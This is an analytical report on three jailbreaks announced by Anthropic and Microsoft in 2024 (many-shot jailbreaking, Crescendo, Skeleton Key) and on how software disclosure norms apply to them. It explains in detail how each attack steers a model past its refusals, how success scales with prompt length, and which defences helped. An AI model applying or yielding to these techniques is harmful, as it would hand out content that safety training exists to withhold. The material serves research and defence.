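# Jailbreaks that AI developers found and announced themselves: many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Skeleton Key

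## Jailbreaks and vulnerability disclosure before April 2024

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Between April and June 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistants, announced three new jailbreaks that each worked on models from several competing developers. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), published on 2 April, describes an attack that fills one long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Later that month Microsoft announced Crescendo, in which the attacker starts a harmless conversation and steers it in small steps towards the forbidden request. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, published in June, describes an attack that asks a model to amend its own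 rules so that it adds a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. Both companies said they had told other developers and added defences to their own products.

Software companies have customs for handling discoveries like these, and both firms borrowed terms from them, such as "vulnerability", advance briefing and "responsible disclosure". How well those customs apply to jailbreaks depends on what a refusal is technically.

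### How a chat model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It retains much of what the text contained, including harmful instructions. The developer then trains the model to decline harmful requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer prefers. Most of the knowledge remains in the model after this safety training. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the paper that introduced Crescendo, describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

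Developers combine training with other safeguards. Application builders usually write a system message, a set of standing instructions that the model should rank above the user's. Separate classifiers filter the model's inputs and outputs. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) listed the safeguards around Bing Chat, its search chatbot: standing instructions, classifiers, content filters, and a cap on the number of exchanges in a session "to limit conversational drift". Microsoft thus already treated long conversations as a risk some months before it announced Crescendo.

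A system message works only through the model, so anything that influences the model can also influence how it interprets the system message. A filter operates outside the conversation, but it stops only what it can recognise. Russinovich and his co-authors observe that filters work well against most known jailbreaks because the attacker's text contains something identifiably malicious. A multi-turn attack spreads a jailbreak over several messages, none of which needs to look harmful on its own, so a filter has less to detect.

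Refusal is a learned tendency. A language model computes probabilities for the next token from all the text in its context, and safety training shifts those probabilities towards refusing. Other material in the prompt can shift them back, whereas a conventional program enforces a rule by checking a condition, which gives the same result every time. Russinovich and his co-authors cite an analysis by Wei and colleagues that describes two ways this happens. The first is competing objectives: the model has also learned to follow instructions and to continue a text consistently, and an attacker can use these tendencies to overcome refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model has abilities in areas that safety training covered thinly, such as less common languages.

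The amount of text an attacker could put in a prompt grew greatly in the year before April 2024. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. According to Anthropic, it was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and 1,000,000 or more for some models by the time Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking. A longer window leaves more room for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Each example dialogue in such a prompt is called a shot. Anthropic's experiments give the clearest evidence that examples can outweigh training. When its researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse many-shot prompts, the attack still worked but needed more shots.

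The tendency is probabilistic, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. In its summit paper, Microsoft said this is why its red teams, the staff who attack its own systems to find flaws, repeat their tests. This variation also makes the attack success rate, the usual measure of a jailbreak, easy to misread. The rate may be a share of attempts or a share of tasks, and the two can differ widely. If a technique works on 20% of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries each task up to four times will succeed on about 59% of tasks. Russinovich and his co-authors allowed up to four attempts per task in their manual tests, so a success there means that at least one of those attempts worked.

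### Coordinated disclosure in software

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor and keeps it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and ships a patch. One or both of them then publish the details, and the vendor credits the finder, sometimes with money. In 2023 Microsoft paid up to $250,000 for flaws in some products. Its programme for AI flaws, which began that October with the AI version of Bing, paid up to $15,000.

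Coordinated disclosure used to be called responsible disclosure, and the AI companies still used the older name in 2024. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC treats the two names as synonyms but prefers "coordinated", arguing that "responsible" draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. It takes on cases that a single researcher would struggle to manage, such as a flaw that affects many vendors.

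The embargo has a fixed length because both disclosure and secrecy carry risks. CERT/CC warns that publicizing a problem without a remedy can help attackers, but users deserve to know about flaws in products they depend on, and a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from any vendor, gives vendors 90 days. If a fix reaches users within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes at the deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* tracker showed the 90-day rule still in use in late 2026.

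CERT/CC plans to disclose a vulnerability 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, according to its *Overview of the Coordination Process*. It shortens the period if it has evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It lengthens the period for threats that need "hard changes", meaning changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It also posts statements from vendors, so readers can see where a company disputes the assessment.

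A published flaw normally receives a CVE number, an identifier in a common public catalogue, so a hospital's IT department and a security firm can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. It usually also receives a severity rating, which helps the department decide what to patch first.

### Where a jailbreak fits badly

A software patch normally removes the defect, and the old exploit stops working on every machine that installs the update. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to remove, so developers rely on mitigations, which make an attack harder or rarer without necessarily ending it. Further training makes the model less likely to comply, and filters catch the forms of the attack that they recognise. An embargo normally ends when a fix is released, but jailbreaks have no equally clear endpoint, so a developer has to decide how much reduction is enough before anyone publishes.

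People disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Google defends its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides may mean different things by a fix. Developers can sometimes quickly teach a filter to catch a known family of attacks. When the three announcements came out, though, no developer had managed to remove the weakness that such a family exploits. The quick kind of fix is enough for an embargo to make sense, which favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the narrow question of whether reporting is worthwhile.

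The number of companies affected also complicates disclosure. Skeleton Key worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. It was also a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request, from explosives to self-harm. Software flaws can also affect several vendors, and CERT/CC exists partly to deal with such cases. But those vendors tend to share a component or a standard, and whoever maintains it can repair it for all of them. Chat model developers share a general training method that nobody maintains, so each has to devise and test its own defence. Any single publication date will therefore put no pressure on the fastest developers and leave the slowest exposed.

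Jailbreaks also differ from ordinary software flaws in whom they harm. An attacker who exploits an ordinary flaw gets at somebody else's data or machine, whereas a jailbreaker is a user with legitimate access to the model. Microsoft stressed this in both its announcements, writing that Crescendo posed no direct threat to other users' privacy or to the security of the AI system itself, and that Skeleton Key gave no access to another user's data. This is correct, and it helps to explain why security programmes built to protect customers tend to leave jailbreaks out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that the programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded them. But a jailbreak can do serious harm to people who never used the product, for example if the model helps someone to build a weapon.

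In 2024 the industry had no common identifier for jailbreaks and no agreed severity score. A shared scoring scheme for even one category, cyber misuse, appeared only in 2026. Microsoft had issued its own severity classification for AI flaws in 2023, but outsiders could not use it to compare Microsoft's flaws with a competitor's. None of the three announcements carried a CVE number or a severity rating. Anyone who wanted to know which products a technique affected, and whether their makers had since dealt with it, had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

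Publishing a jailbreak also carries more risk than publishing a software vulnerability. Once a vendor has patched a program, the details endanger mainly those who have not updated. A jailbreak may need no technical skill, and an accurate description gives readers most of what they need to use it. Microsoft went beyond describing Crescendo and Skeleton Key and added automated versions of both to PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. Security researchers have long released working exploits so that defenders can test their own systems, but usually after a patch is available.

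### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, accepted a list of voluntary commitments that the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The heading of the second commitment, which bears most directly on jailbreaks, says that companies will "work toward" sharing information on several subjects, including attempts to circumvent safeguards. In the text under that heading, the companies commit only to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which "can facilitate" the sharing of such information. The administration's summary, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, drops this qualification and says that the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry", including on attempts to circumvent safeguards. The commitments themselves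 do not support the conclusion that Anthropic had a duty to warn its competitors about many-shot jailbreaking, although someone who had read only the summary would draw it.

Under the fourth commitment, companies would set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, or add AI systems to their existing bounty programs. It covers only systems more powerful than those on the market in July 2023, which excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2, the model on which Anthropic later demonstrated many-shot jailbreaking. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. They had no enforcement mechanism, and the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, carried by PBS (2023), that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

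Microsoft endorsed the whole White House list and announced further promises of its own in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023). The document that set out these promises is more specific than anything in the White House text. In it, Microsoft (2023) undertook to disclose vulnerabilities in its AI technologies through its CVE process, to follow coordinated disclosure for flaws in the supply chain, and to publish no vulnerability information that might put customers, suppliers, partners or competitors "in imminent danger". Whether these promises covered Crescendo and Skeleton Key depends on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the missing CVE numbers are hard to reconcile with the promise to disclose through the CVE process. If it does not, because the security of the system stays intact, then the promise to protect competitors does not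 apply either, and Microsoft's warnings to other vendors went beyond what the document required.

AI developers were still working out how to tell one another about vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In a joint statement that October, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they said they were developing a process for sharing information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Microsoft's summit paper described an earlier stage, in which the Forum was helping "to scope" such a process. Anthropic wrote in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that it was piloting one with other labs, modelled on software disclosure, and said nobody yet knew what best practice would look like. None of these statements sets a deadline for notifying a competitor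 or a minimum period before publication.

The last promise before the announcements came in February 2024, in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. Its principles concern state-backed hackers, organised manipulators and criminal syndicates. When Microsoft detects one of these groups using another company's AI service, it will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data. Microsoft's Crescendo post later cited these principles as an example of its commitment to "share information on novel, potential threats". They do not cover a researcher's discovery of a new jailbreak when no hostile group is involved, so the example shows a habit of sharing but no obligation to disclose Crescendo.

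In March 2025, nine months after Microsoft announced Skeleton Key, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed a formal agreement with each other that mentions jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

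## Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking, April 2024

Anthropic's announcement of many-shot jailbreaking was the first of the three and came almost a year before that agreement existed. The company published a blog post and a research paper on the same day, after briefing rival developers. One of its four stated reasons for going public was that the attack was simple enough for others to find. A revised version of the paper, by Cem Anil and more than thirty co-authors, passed peer review and appeared later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The two versions agree on the main results but differ on a few details, which matter mostly for the theory and for one of the training experiments.

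### How the attack works

The attacker writes the invented dialogues as one long transcript in which an assistant answers every harmful question, then adds the question they actually want answered at the end. A safety-trained model still refuses after only a few dialogues, but after hundreds it tends to answer, as the assistant in the transcript did.

Anthropic's researchers generated the dialogues with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the dialogues, formatted them like an ordinary conversation with the target model, and sent the whole text as a single query. Outsiders cannot access Anthropic's internal model, but the researchers noted that an openly available one would also work.

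The attack needs a long context window to hold its examples. In the main experiment the longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the published results go up to 205 dialogues, so each dialogue probably took about 340 tokens. The 4,000-token window typical of early 2023 could have held about a dozen. With 16 dialogues, the attack succeeded on fewer than 6% of questions in every category of harm the researchers tested. Other researchers had already studied versions with a handful of examples, and the new finding was the effect of using hundreds.

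In its plain form, the attack also needs access to the model through an API, the interface that lets developers send text to a model from their own programs. The consumer products ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. This limits the likely attackers to people with a developer account, which is easy to get, and the researchers specified that the restriction applies to the attack "without bells and whistles".

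### What the experiments found

The researchers ran their tests on Claude 2.0 unless they stated otherwise. For the most serious test, they had the helpful-only model write about 2,500 questions for each of four categories of forbidden content taken from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They measured how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to the final question as the number of invented dialogues grew. The table shows some of Anthropic's results as the percentage of questions that drew a harmful answer.

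| Dialogues in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Every figure in the original results is a multiple of 1/256, so each one presumably comes from 256 questions with a single attempt at each. If so, the attack success rate is the same whether counted by task or by attempt. An attacker who could retry would succeed on a larger share of tasks. The researchers published no error bars, saying they preferred to spend a fixed computing budget on more datasets. With samples of this size, a difference of three or four percentage points between two figures could easily be chance.

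Anthropic said that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. The table supports the first claim, since four dialogues produced at most one harmful answer in 256. The second claim is somewhat overstated for these questions, because even at 205 dialogues Claude 2.0 withheld a harmful answer to more than half of the questions about violence and hatred. The researchers' statement that they saw no plateau is better supported. Between 128 and 205 dialogues, the success rate rose by at least ten percentage points in three of the four categories and levelled off only for discrimination.

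To score the responses, the researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and asked it to separate refusals from potentially harmful answers. It matched human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 test cases, which is accurate enough for the trend in the table. The scoring did not check whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone, so the rates show how often the model complied but are weak evidence of how much a real attacker would have gained.

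Two other tests measured milder misbehaviour. In one, the invented dialogues showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions. The researchers then asked Claude 2.0 harmless questions from a set of 568 that people had written for an earlier project. It took around 8 dialogues to make more than half of its replies insulting, and 256 to make more than 90% insulting. In the other test, the model answered yes-or-no questions designed to detect traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and a drive to acquire resources. With more than 128 dialogues, it gave the malevolent answer almost every time.

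The researchers also used the personality test to compare models from different companies. They ran its psychopathy questions on Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. About 128 dialogues were enough to make all five give the malevolent answer. Llama 2's context window held only 4,096 tokens, so it could presumably be tested only because the questions are short.

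Anthropic announced that many-shot jailbreaking was effective on its own models and on those of other companies, which most readers would take to mean that GPT-4 had given out dangerous instructions. In the published experiments, GPT-4 only answered "yes" or "no" as a psychopath might, and the questions about weapons, fraud and regulated goods went only to Claude 2.0. The paper therefore doesn't directly show that the technique gets dangerous instructions from other companies' models. It probably does, because all five models followed the same kind of curve, and it would be surprising if a technique that so completely overrides the training against psychopathic answers had no effect on the training against dangerous instructions.

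Google's models are missing from the comparison. The researchers explained in a footnote that Google DeepMind's models did not provide log-probabilities, the figures for how likely a model is to give a particular answer, which they needed for their main chart. Counting malevolent answers does not require these figures, and the researchers published such counts for the other five models. The gap is awkward because Google's models had the most room for this attack. The researchers' own example of a very long context window, 10 million tokens, comes from Google's report on Gemini 1.5.

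### Topics the attacker knows nothing about

Many-shot jailbreaking can work even when the invented dialogues cover different subjects from the final question. This makes the attack much more worrying, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon may not need examples of such help to build the prompt. Anthropic's researchers tested this by keeping the final question in the deception category and changing where the examples came from. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

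Deception was a favourable case. When the researchers repeated the test with each category in turn as the target, the attack was somewhat less effective in most of them, though its success still rose steadily with the number of dialogues. They concluded that variety among the examples is what matters, and that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak. This is best read as a possibility, because all four categories came from the same question-writing model and the same style of prompt, so a question from a left-out category was still fairly similar to the examples. A request for specialist technical knowledge would be less similar, and the mismatch experiments do not include one.

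The mismatch result suggests that Claude 2.0 picks up a general pattern from the examples, which is that the assistant answers whatever it is asked. If the model were copying content, varied examples on other topics would have little effect.

### The HarmBench run

A separate group within the team, led by Rajashree Agrawal, repeated the attack with its own code and slightly different design choices. It used HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks on a fixed list of harmful requests. On 200 of those requests, prompts with 128 dialogues succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0. The highest rate HarmBench's creators had reported on that model for any technique of the same type was 2%, for PAIR, an automated method in which another language model writes the attack. Several techniques, including prompts written by people, had never worked on Claude 2.0. The group raised its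 success rate to about 40% by combining many-shot prompts with older jailbreaks from the benchmark.

In this comparison, HarmBench's creators scored answers with their own classifier, while Agrawal's group used GPT-4. On 200,000 answers that HarmBench had already labelled, the two agreed 91% of the time, and when they disagreed, GPT-4 had usually rated the answer harmless. The change of judge is therefore more likely to have narrowed the gap between 31% and 2% than to have widened it. Agrawal's group also suspected that their figure was too low for some kinds of request, because the categories with the fewest entries in the benchmark supplied the fewest examples to the prompts and had the lowest success rates.

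Anthropic's researchers call this section of their paper an "independent replication", though in the text they describe it as an unofficial attempt at one. Co-authors tested Claude 2.0 again using independent code, which rules out a bug in the main experiment as the explanation for the results. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, the researchers said they could not release their code and data because these, like most of the models, were proprietary. Anyone with API access could try the attack, but the experiments on training and model size needed internal versions of Claude.

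### The power law

The researchers' most useful contribution was to replace the question of whether the attack works with the question of how fast it improves. Success rates are a blunt instrument for this. A rate of zero out of 256 looks the same whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. So they measured the log-probability of a harmful answer directly, which picks up a change even when the model would almost never give the answer. Averaged over many questions, the result follows a simple formula:

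−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the expected negative log-probability of the harmful answer. P is the probability the model assigns to that answer, E means the average over questions and prompts, and the minus sign turns the result into a positive number. A probability of 1 gives 0, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. A lower number therefore means a more successful attack. On the right side:

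- n is the number of shots, that is, invented dialogues in the prompt.
- C sets the starting height of the curve. It is large when the model is very unlikely to comply after a single example.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the curve falls as the attacker adds examples.
- K is a floor. However many examples the prompt contains, the value never drops below it.

When K is zero, the formula is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. C fixes where the line starts, so the researchers call it the intercept, and α is the line's steepness, or slope.

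Suppose, for illustration, that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. These values do not come from any model. With one example, the formula gives 10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With 16 examples, it gives 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, a probability of about 0.08. With 256 examples, and still no change to the model, it gives 10 divided by 16, or 0.625, a probability of about 0.54.

If the developer trains the model further and doubles C to 20, the formula gives 1.25 at 256 examples, and the probability falls to about 0.29. But the attacker can get back to 0.625 by using 1,024 examples, four times as many, because 20 divided by 32 is 0.625. If the training had halved α to 0.25 instead, the attacker would have needed 65,536 examples for the same result. At about 340 tokens per dialogue, as in Anthropic's main experiment, that is more than 22 million tokens, well over the longest window the researchers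 mention. If the training had raised K to 3, no number of examples would have pushed the probability above about 0.05.

The formula converts cleanly to a probability only when the answer is very short, as with the yes-or-no personality questions. For a full written answer, it tracks the probability of that exact text, which is minuscule even for a model that complies every time. On the malicious questions, the measured values were in the hundreds. The curve still falls in a regular way as examples are added, but it doesn't give a success rate. This is a known difficulty with the measure. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which studied ordinary tasks with hundreds of examples in the prompt, found that a model's next-token prediction error has limits as a guide to how well it does the task. The power law therefore needs to be read alongside the success rates in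 the table above, and it helps Anthropic's case that both move in the same direction.

The researchers first used the formula to test different ways of labelling the speakers in the transcript, because a developer might try to detect the attack by looking for the repeated labels. Changing the labels moved the intercept but left the slope much the same. If anything, unusual labels appeared to help the attack, perhaps because safety training had covered them less. The model's internal representation of an unfamiliar label also came to resemble that of the normal one over the first few dialogues. A filter that depends on one fixed format would therefore miss many of these attacks.

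### Why the curve looks like learning

The researchers also gave Claude 2.0, before its fine-tuning, increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question sets on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, and its error again fell along power laws. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a case of in-context learning. Agarwal and colleagues offer further support, having found that models could override biases from their original training when given many examples, but not when given only a few. Overriding a learned tendency to refuse looks like a harmful use of the same effect.

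Many processes slow down in this way, so a shared curve does not prove a shared mechanism. Anthropic's team tried to strengthen the link with a small mathematical model, in which one component of the network averages a signal from each example. As examples accumulate, the average approaches a fixed value, and its distance from that value shrinks as a power of n. In the April paper, the team found that this distance is proportional to 1/√n when the examples vary and 1/n when they are exact repetitions. In the conference version, they averaged over randomly drawn examples, which cancels the 1/√n term, and arrived at 1/n in general. They left testing the model for later. Because the predicted exponent could double between drafts, the theory does not constrain the measurements very tightly, and the case for a shared mechanism rests mainly on the matching curves.

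If many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism as in-context learning, a developer who weakens that mechanism to stop the attack also weakens the product. In-context learning is one of the main things customers pay for. For example, a company that puts fifty reports in its preferred style into a prompt relies on the model to imitate them.

Among several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success, and their exponents were higher, meaning they learned faster from the prompt. Anthropic called this particularly concerning because larger models are potentially the most harmful. In an appendix, however, the researchers found that a formula with the same exponent at every size described an older family of models well on questions about common misconceptions and on school mathematics problems. Size changed only the general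 level of the curve. The same formula did not hold for the psychopathy questions. The blog post's wording, that the attack is "often" more effective on larger models, is about right.

### Why training only delayed the attack

A developer would first try more of the safety training that already works for ordinary harmful requests. The researchers tracked the curve through the two standard stages of that training, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. As training went on, C rose, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a short prompt. But the exponent did not fall, so each additional dialogue in the prompt still eroded the refusal at the same rate, from a higher starting point.

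They then trained models on the attack itself. For fine-tuning, they built a dataset of many-shot prompts with up to ten dialogues, paired each prompt with a harmless answer, and tested the result on prompts with up to 30 dialogues. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the part of the training mix that normally teaches harmlessness with many-shot prompts, again up to ten dialogues long, so that training penalised the model whenever the attack worked. They ran this second experiment on a smaller model, which the Anthropic paper of April identifies as Claude Instant and the conference version describes as a smaller instance of Claude 2.0. Increasing the attack's share of the mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

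Both methods raised C but left α largely unaffected, and the researchers saw no significant shift in K. As in the worked example, an attacker could offset a doubling of C by making the prompt four times as long. Anthropic wrote in its blog post that this kind of mitigation "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Another result from the fine-tuning experiment helps to explain why the exponent did not change. The researchers also gave the trained model prompts whose dialogues showed an assistant behaving well. Extra examples of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely, because the model had already learned to give good answers without them. Examples of bad behaviour still made bad answers more likely. Training had changed the model's default behaviour but not its readiness to learn from examples in the prompt. An unchanged exponent is what one should expect if learning from examples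 is a separate and more general ability than refusal. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" is more cautious in its wording and does not test this explanation separately.

If a product limits prompt length, raising the intercept may push the required number of dialogues past that limit, and the researchers conceded that this might be enough for such products. But attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks. When the researchers added an older jailbreak that exploits competing objectives, success rose at every length they tried. A combination of this kind can lower the intercept that training has raised, and because the number of dialogues needed depends exponentially on the intercept, a modest reduction undoes much of the gain. Another technique, which uses a computer search to find strings of characters that provoke compliance, helped a great deal with short prompts and much less with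 long ones. Limiting the context window would be the simplest fix, but Anthropic rejected it because users would lose the benefit of long inputs.

The experiment shows that two sensible training methods did not change the slope over the short range that the researchers examined. They trained on ten dialogues at most and tested on 30, while the attack is most harmful above 100. The claim that training fails at arbitrary length is therefore an extrapolation from a trend that was linear in the range they tested. They did not try training on prompts with hundreds of dialogues, and they said explicitly that qualitatively different training might do better. A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), flattened the slope by combining fine-tuning with a step that cleans the input, so the 2024 result applies to the methods that Anthropic tried and does not establish a general limit.

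### The defences that Anthropic announced

After setting training aside, the researchers tested two ways of changing the prompt before the model reads it, using prompts with 8 to 205 dialogues.

The first, which they called In-Context Defense and took from earlier work by other researchers, counters the attack with its own method by putting examples of refusals at the front of the prompt. The team selected 20 additional harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0 refusing them, and placed the exchanges ahead of each many-shot prompt. According to the paper's main text, this cut the success rate on deception questions from 61% to 54% for attacks with 205 dialogues. More refusals might have worked better, but the researchers thought a defence that had to grow with the size of the attack was impractical.

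The second, Cautionary Warning Defense, came from co-author Francesco Mosconi. It adds plain text before and after the user's prompt, warning the model that someone may be trying to trick it and reminding it that it may refuse. The attack's success rate at 205 dialogues fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low at every shorter length. Position may be part of the reason, since the second reminder comes after all the invented dialogues and immediately before the model answers. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test the two passages separately.

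The researchers describe the 61% in the main text as the rate for deception, but they say in the appendix that they drew the 256 test questions from all the categories of harm. The detailed results support the appendix, because the undefended rate for deception at 205 dialogues was 72.7%, while the average over the four categories was 59%. If the appendix is right, the defence worked on a broader range of requests than the main text claims. On a sample of 256, 2% is about five questions.

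The larger uncertainty is how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness. A warning that made a model suspicious of everything it read would also stop the attack, but it would ruin the product. The researchers did not test whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless questions or do worse on ordinary long prompts, and said that future work should look at the trade-off. They also did not report trying the defence against an attacker who expected it, or against the combined attacks that had done so well earlier in the paper. In the NeurIPS checklist, under safeguards, they wrote that they had provided "an effective mitigation", but the evidence supports that claim only for the attack in its standard form.

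The blog post describes the defence behind the same numbers differently from the paper. Anthropic credits its better results to "classification and modification of the prompt" before it reaches the model, and says that one such technique cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. The paper's defence adds the warning to every prompt in the test, and the paper describes no step that first classifies prompts as likely attacks.

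Anthropic may have been describing a system under development, in which a classifier would pick out suspicious prompts and add the warning only to those. The post compares the approach to one Anthropic used for election questions, where a system identified the relevant queries and offered additional context. That would be a sensible design, because most users would never see the warning and its effect on usefulness would matter much less. But it would perform differently from the version in the paper, because any attack the classifier missed would reach the model without a warning. The attack success rate would then depend on how many attacks the classifier missed, a figure that neither document gives. A reader of the post alone would credit the classifier with a result that, judging by the paper, came from the added text.

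Anthropic also said in the post that it had put some mitigations in place and was working on others, but it did not name the ones in use, so it is unclear what protected customers at the time. It said it was still examining the prompt-based methods and how much they reduced the models' usefulness, including for Claude 3, the model family that had by then succeeded Claude 2.0. All the published figures for the defences come from Claude 2.0.

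## Microsoft's Crescendo, April 2024

The Crescendo paper came out on 2 April 2024, the same day Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking, according to SC World's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Later that month, Microsoft published a blog post explaining what it had done about the attack. Both jailbreaks use earlier text in a conversation to change what a model does next. In many-shot jailbreaking the attacker writes that text in advance, whereas in Crescendo the model under attack writes most of it.

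### How the conversation escalates

The attacker opens with a harmless, general question on a subject close to the forbidden one. Each later message refers back to the model's latest answer and asks for slightly more. The attacker never has to state the goal, because by the final step the model's own replies contain most of the material and the last request only has to refer to it. Microsoft said the attack usually succeeds in fewer than 10 turns.

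Crescendo is much easier to carry out than many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker does not need invented dialogues, a long context window or a developer account, and the researchers ran some of their tests in the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini services. The only technical requirement is that the system keeps a history of the conversation, as any chat assistant must.

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, an article for the online magazine of the computing association USENIX, compare the attack to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The more mechanical explanation in Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack*, is that language models weight recent text heavily, continue patterns, and treat text they generated themselves as reliable. The comparison with psychology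 describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't show that models comply for the reasons people do. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers measured the effect of each step.

### The profanity experiment

The researchers ran these experiments on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Because Meta publishes the model's weights, the researchers could read the probability of each next word directly instead of running the model many times and counting results.

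Microsoft's researchers began with a friendly sentence from one man to another and added progressively angrier context, which significantly raised the probability that the model would continue with a swear word. The prompt contained no request, so this is ordinary text prediction, the same process by which other material in a prompt can make a model less likely to refuse.

The second experiment used a short Crescendo conversation of three requests. The first was about the history of swearing, and the second was about the history of one particular swear word. The third was for a new paragraph containing that word, but referred to it only with a pronoun. Llama 2 tends to begin a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two opening words to measure compliance.

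The model complied with the request about the particular word 36.2% of the time when it came first and 99.99% of the time when it followed the general request. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time at the end of the full conversation, but only 17.3% of the time when the researchers left out the opening question. Compliance fell below 1% when they repeated the full conversation but changed the last message to name the kind of word it wanted instead of using the pronoun.

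In both versions of the full conversation, the model had just written about the swear word, and the final message asked for the same paragraph. Llama 2's refusal therefore depended heavily on whether the latest message named the forbidden word, and much less on what the user was asking for across the whole conversation.

The researchers also took the model's last reply before the final request, added it to the conversation one sentence at a time, and measured the probability of compliance after each addition. The probability rose as they added sentences, and the fourth had the largest effect. It still reached 100% when they deleted that sentence, and again when they went on removing the most influential sentence that remained, so a defender could not stop this attack by deleting one dangerous phrase. The rise faltered only where a sentence reminded the model what the task involved, for example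 by mentioning that the word was controversial.

These measurements come from a single model and a very mild offence, and a reply that opens with "Sure" may still be harmless. They show how gradual escalation weakens a refusal, but they don't measure how often it would produce something dangerous.

### Why a filter on single messages misses it

Microsoft's standard protection against malicious prompts was an input filter that rejected messages if it detected harmful intent. In the profanity conversation, the user asks about history in the first two messages and replaces the offending word with a pronoun in the third. None of these messages looks harmful on its own, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block students and historians. Microsoft wrote that keywords were not enough to detect this kind of harm and that the pattern became clear only when the messages were combined.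 It added that the target model has the same difficulty, since each step follows from text the model has just generated and adds only a small request.

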